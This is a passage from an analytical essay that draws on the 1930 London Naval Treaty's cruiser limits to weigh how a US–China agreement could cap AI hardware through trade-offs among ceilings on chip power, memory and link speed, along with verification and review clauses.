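The two cases differ most in their starting positions. Britain and the United States had already accepted equality as the aim and were arguing about how navies with different mixes of ships could be equal. The American stock of AI hardware is several times the size of China's, and the two governments have not agreed on a target ratio. The cruiser dispute offers a method for trading ceilings once negotiators have settled the overall balance, but it offers little help in settling it.

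### What each side hides

The calculations so far assume that both delegations know which ceiling would constrain each country. In practice, each government would know much more about its own fleet than about its rival's. Outsiders can only estimate SMIC's yield (the share of chips on a wafer that work), how much foreign memory China still has in storage, and what Nvidia's customers plan to build.

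A shadow price depends on these facts. If poor yields limit the Chinese fleet, extra power is worth nothing to China, and Washington could refuse it without affecting the balance. If Huawei has a large hidden stock of chips, power could be worth a great deal. Both governments would have reason to describe every ceiling they wanted raised as a severe burden and every one they were ready to concede as a painful sacrifice. Britain's demand for 70 cruisers shows how unreliable such claims can be. Fanning points out that Jellicoe's argument implied that no number of cruisers would be enough, and suggests that the navy may have kept to 70 because it could expect no more from Parliament.

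Washington could learn more about which limit constrains China by offering it a choice than by asking. For example, it could let China pick either 5% more power or 20% more memory. If China were short of power, it would lose 5% of its possible computing by choosing memory just to mislead Washington, so its choice would be some evidence of what it needed. The method is weaker when chips are the real limit, because neither offer would help at first and the choice would show only what China expected to need later.

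Exchanging data would also help. The 1930 treaty required each navy to tell the others within a month of starting a ship and again within a month of finishing it, and to give the ship's type, tonnage, dimensions and largest gun. A cruiser took years to build, so the other navies had plenty of warning. An Ascend chip takes only about five months to make, so reports at the start and end of production would give far less time to react.

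Each government could declare its finished chips by type every month, with their memory, link speed and rated power. The other side could then estimate which ceiling the fleet would reach first. The declarations would not reveal next year's plans, but a government could leave out smuggled or hidden chips. Beijing would be especially reluctant to declare yields, because Washington could use them to see which export controls were hurting SMIC most. Declaring finished chips instead would avoid that problem and still provide most of the information a treaty needs.

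### Keeping a bargain fair

Even with perfect information, the effect of a concession would change as each side replaced its hardware. Under the American-mix ceilings, for example, China could give up the 40% of its link allowance that its CloudMatrix systems don't use, and at first it would lose no computing. A few years later, it might have to replace those systems with Atlas 950 cabinets, which need more than three times as much link speed for the same amount of sixteen-bit computing. It could then install only 72 cabinets before reaching the link ceiling, instead of 120 with the full allowance, so the concession would reduce its computing by 40%.

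**Scheduled increases** could deal with changes that negotiators expect. If they thought memory would hold China back more by 2028, they could let China's memory allowance grow faster than the American one, but they would have to choose the growth rate in advance. On Epoch AI's central estimates for 2026 to 2028, China's allowance would have to grow 3.3 times as fast to offset Nvidia's widening lead in speed per gigabyte. Depending on where Rubin Ultra falls in the range now under discussion, the right figure could be anywhere from 1.5 to 4.1. A schedule is better than a fixed ceiling, but it should probably run for only a year or two at a time.

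**Limited transfers** need no forecast. The 1930 treaty let countries move tonnage between light cruisers and destroyers, up to 10% of the limit for the category receiving it. A hardware treaty could let a country raise any ceiling by up to 10% if it gave up an equal percentage of another. Under the American-mix ceilings, China could trade 15% of its speed allowance for 10% more power and 5% more memory, which would raise its share from 43% to 48%. When it moved to the Atlas 950, it could trade for link speed instead. Each country could ease its own bottleneck, but its rival would learn from the transfers where that bottleneck was. The United States would gain little at first because its fleet has nothing to spare under these ceilings, so it would want something in return for agreeing to the clause.

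**Review clauses** can handle larger changes, but their success depends on what happens if the review fails. The London treaty required a new conference in 1935 and expired at the end of 1936 unless the parties agreed otherwise. Expiry by default favoured whichever country most wanted to be free of limits. EBSCO's *London Naval Treaty* calls the treaty's success short-lived and notes that Japan was unhappy with its second-class status. If the old ceilings stayed in force by default instead, the country they favoured could refuse to agree to new ones. A yearly review that defaulted to a modest automatic adjustment would give both sides less to gain from stalling.

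The 1930 treaty also had an escape clause, since France and Italy had not accepted its cruiser limits. A country that judged its security threatened by shipbuilding in countries not bound by the limits could raise its own limit after explaining why, and the others could raise theirs in proportion. A hardware treaty between two countries would need a similar clause in case a third country built a large fleet of AI hardware. But equal percentage increases would affect the two countries differently. If both raised their power ceilings by 10% under the American mix, China would gain 5% more computing and the United States would gain none.

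Negotiators could also slow the replacement of hardware so that the agreed exchange rates between ceilings stayed accurate for longer. The naval treaty set minimum ages for replacing ships, and a hardware treaty could similarly require operators to keep a chip for several years before replacing it. China might welcome such a rule while its next machines use so much power and link speed, as long as it could still replace chips that failed. The United States would find the rule much harder to accept because frequent upgrades are widening its hardware lead.
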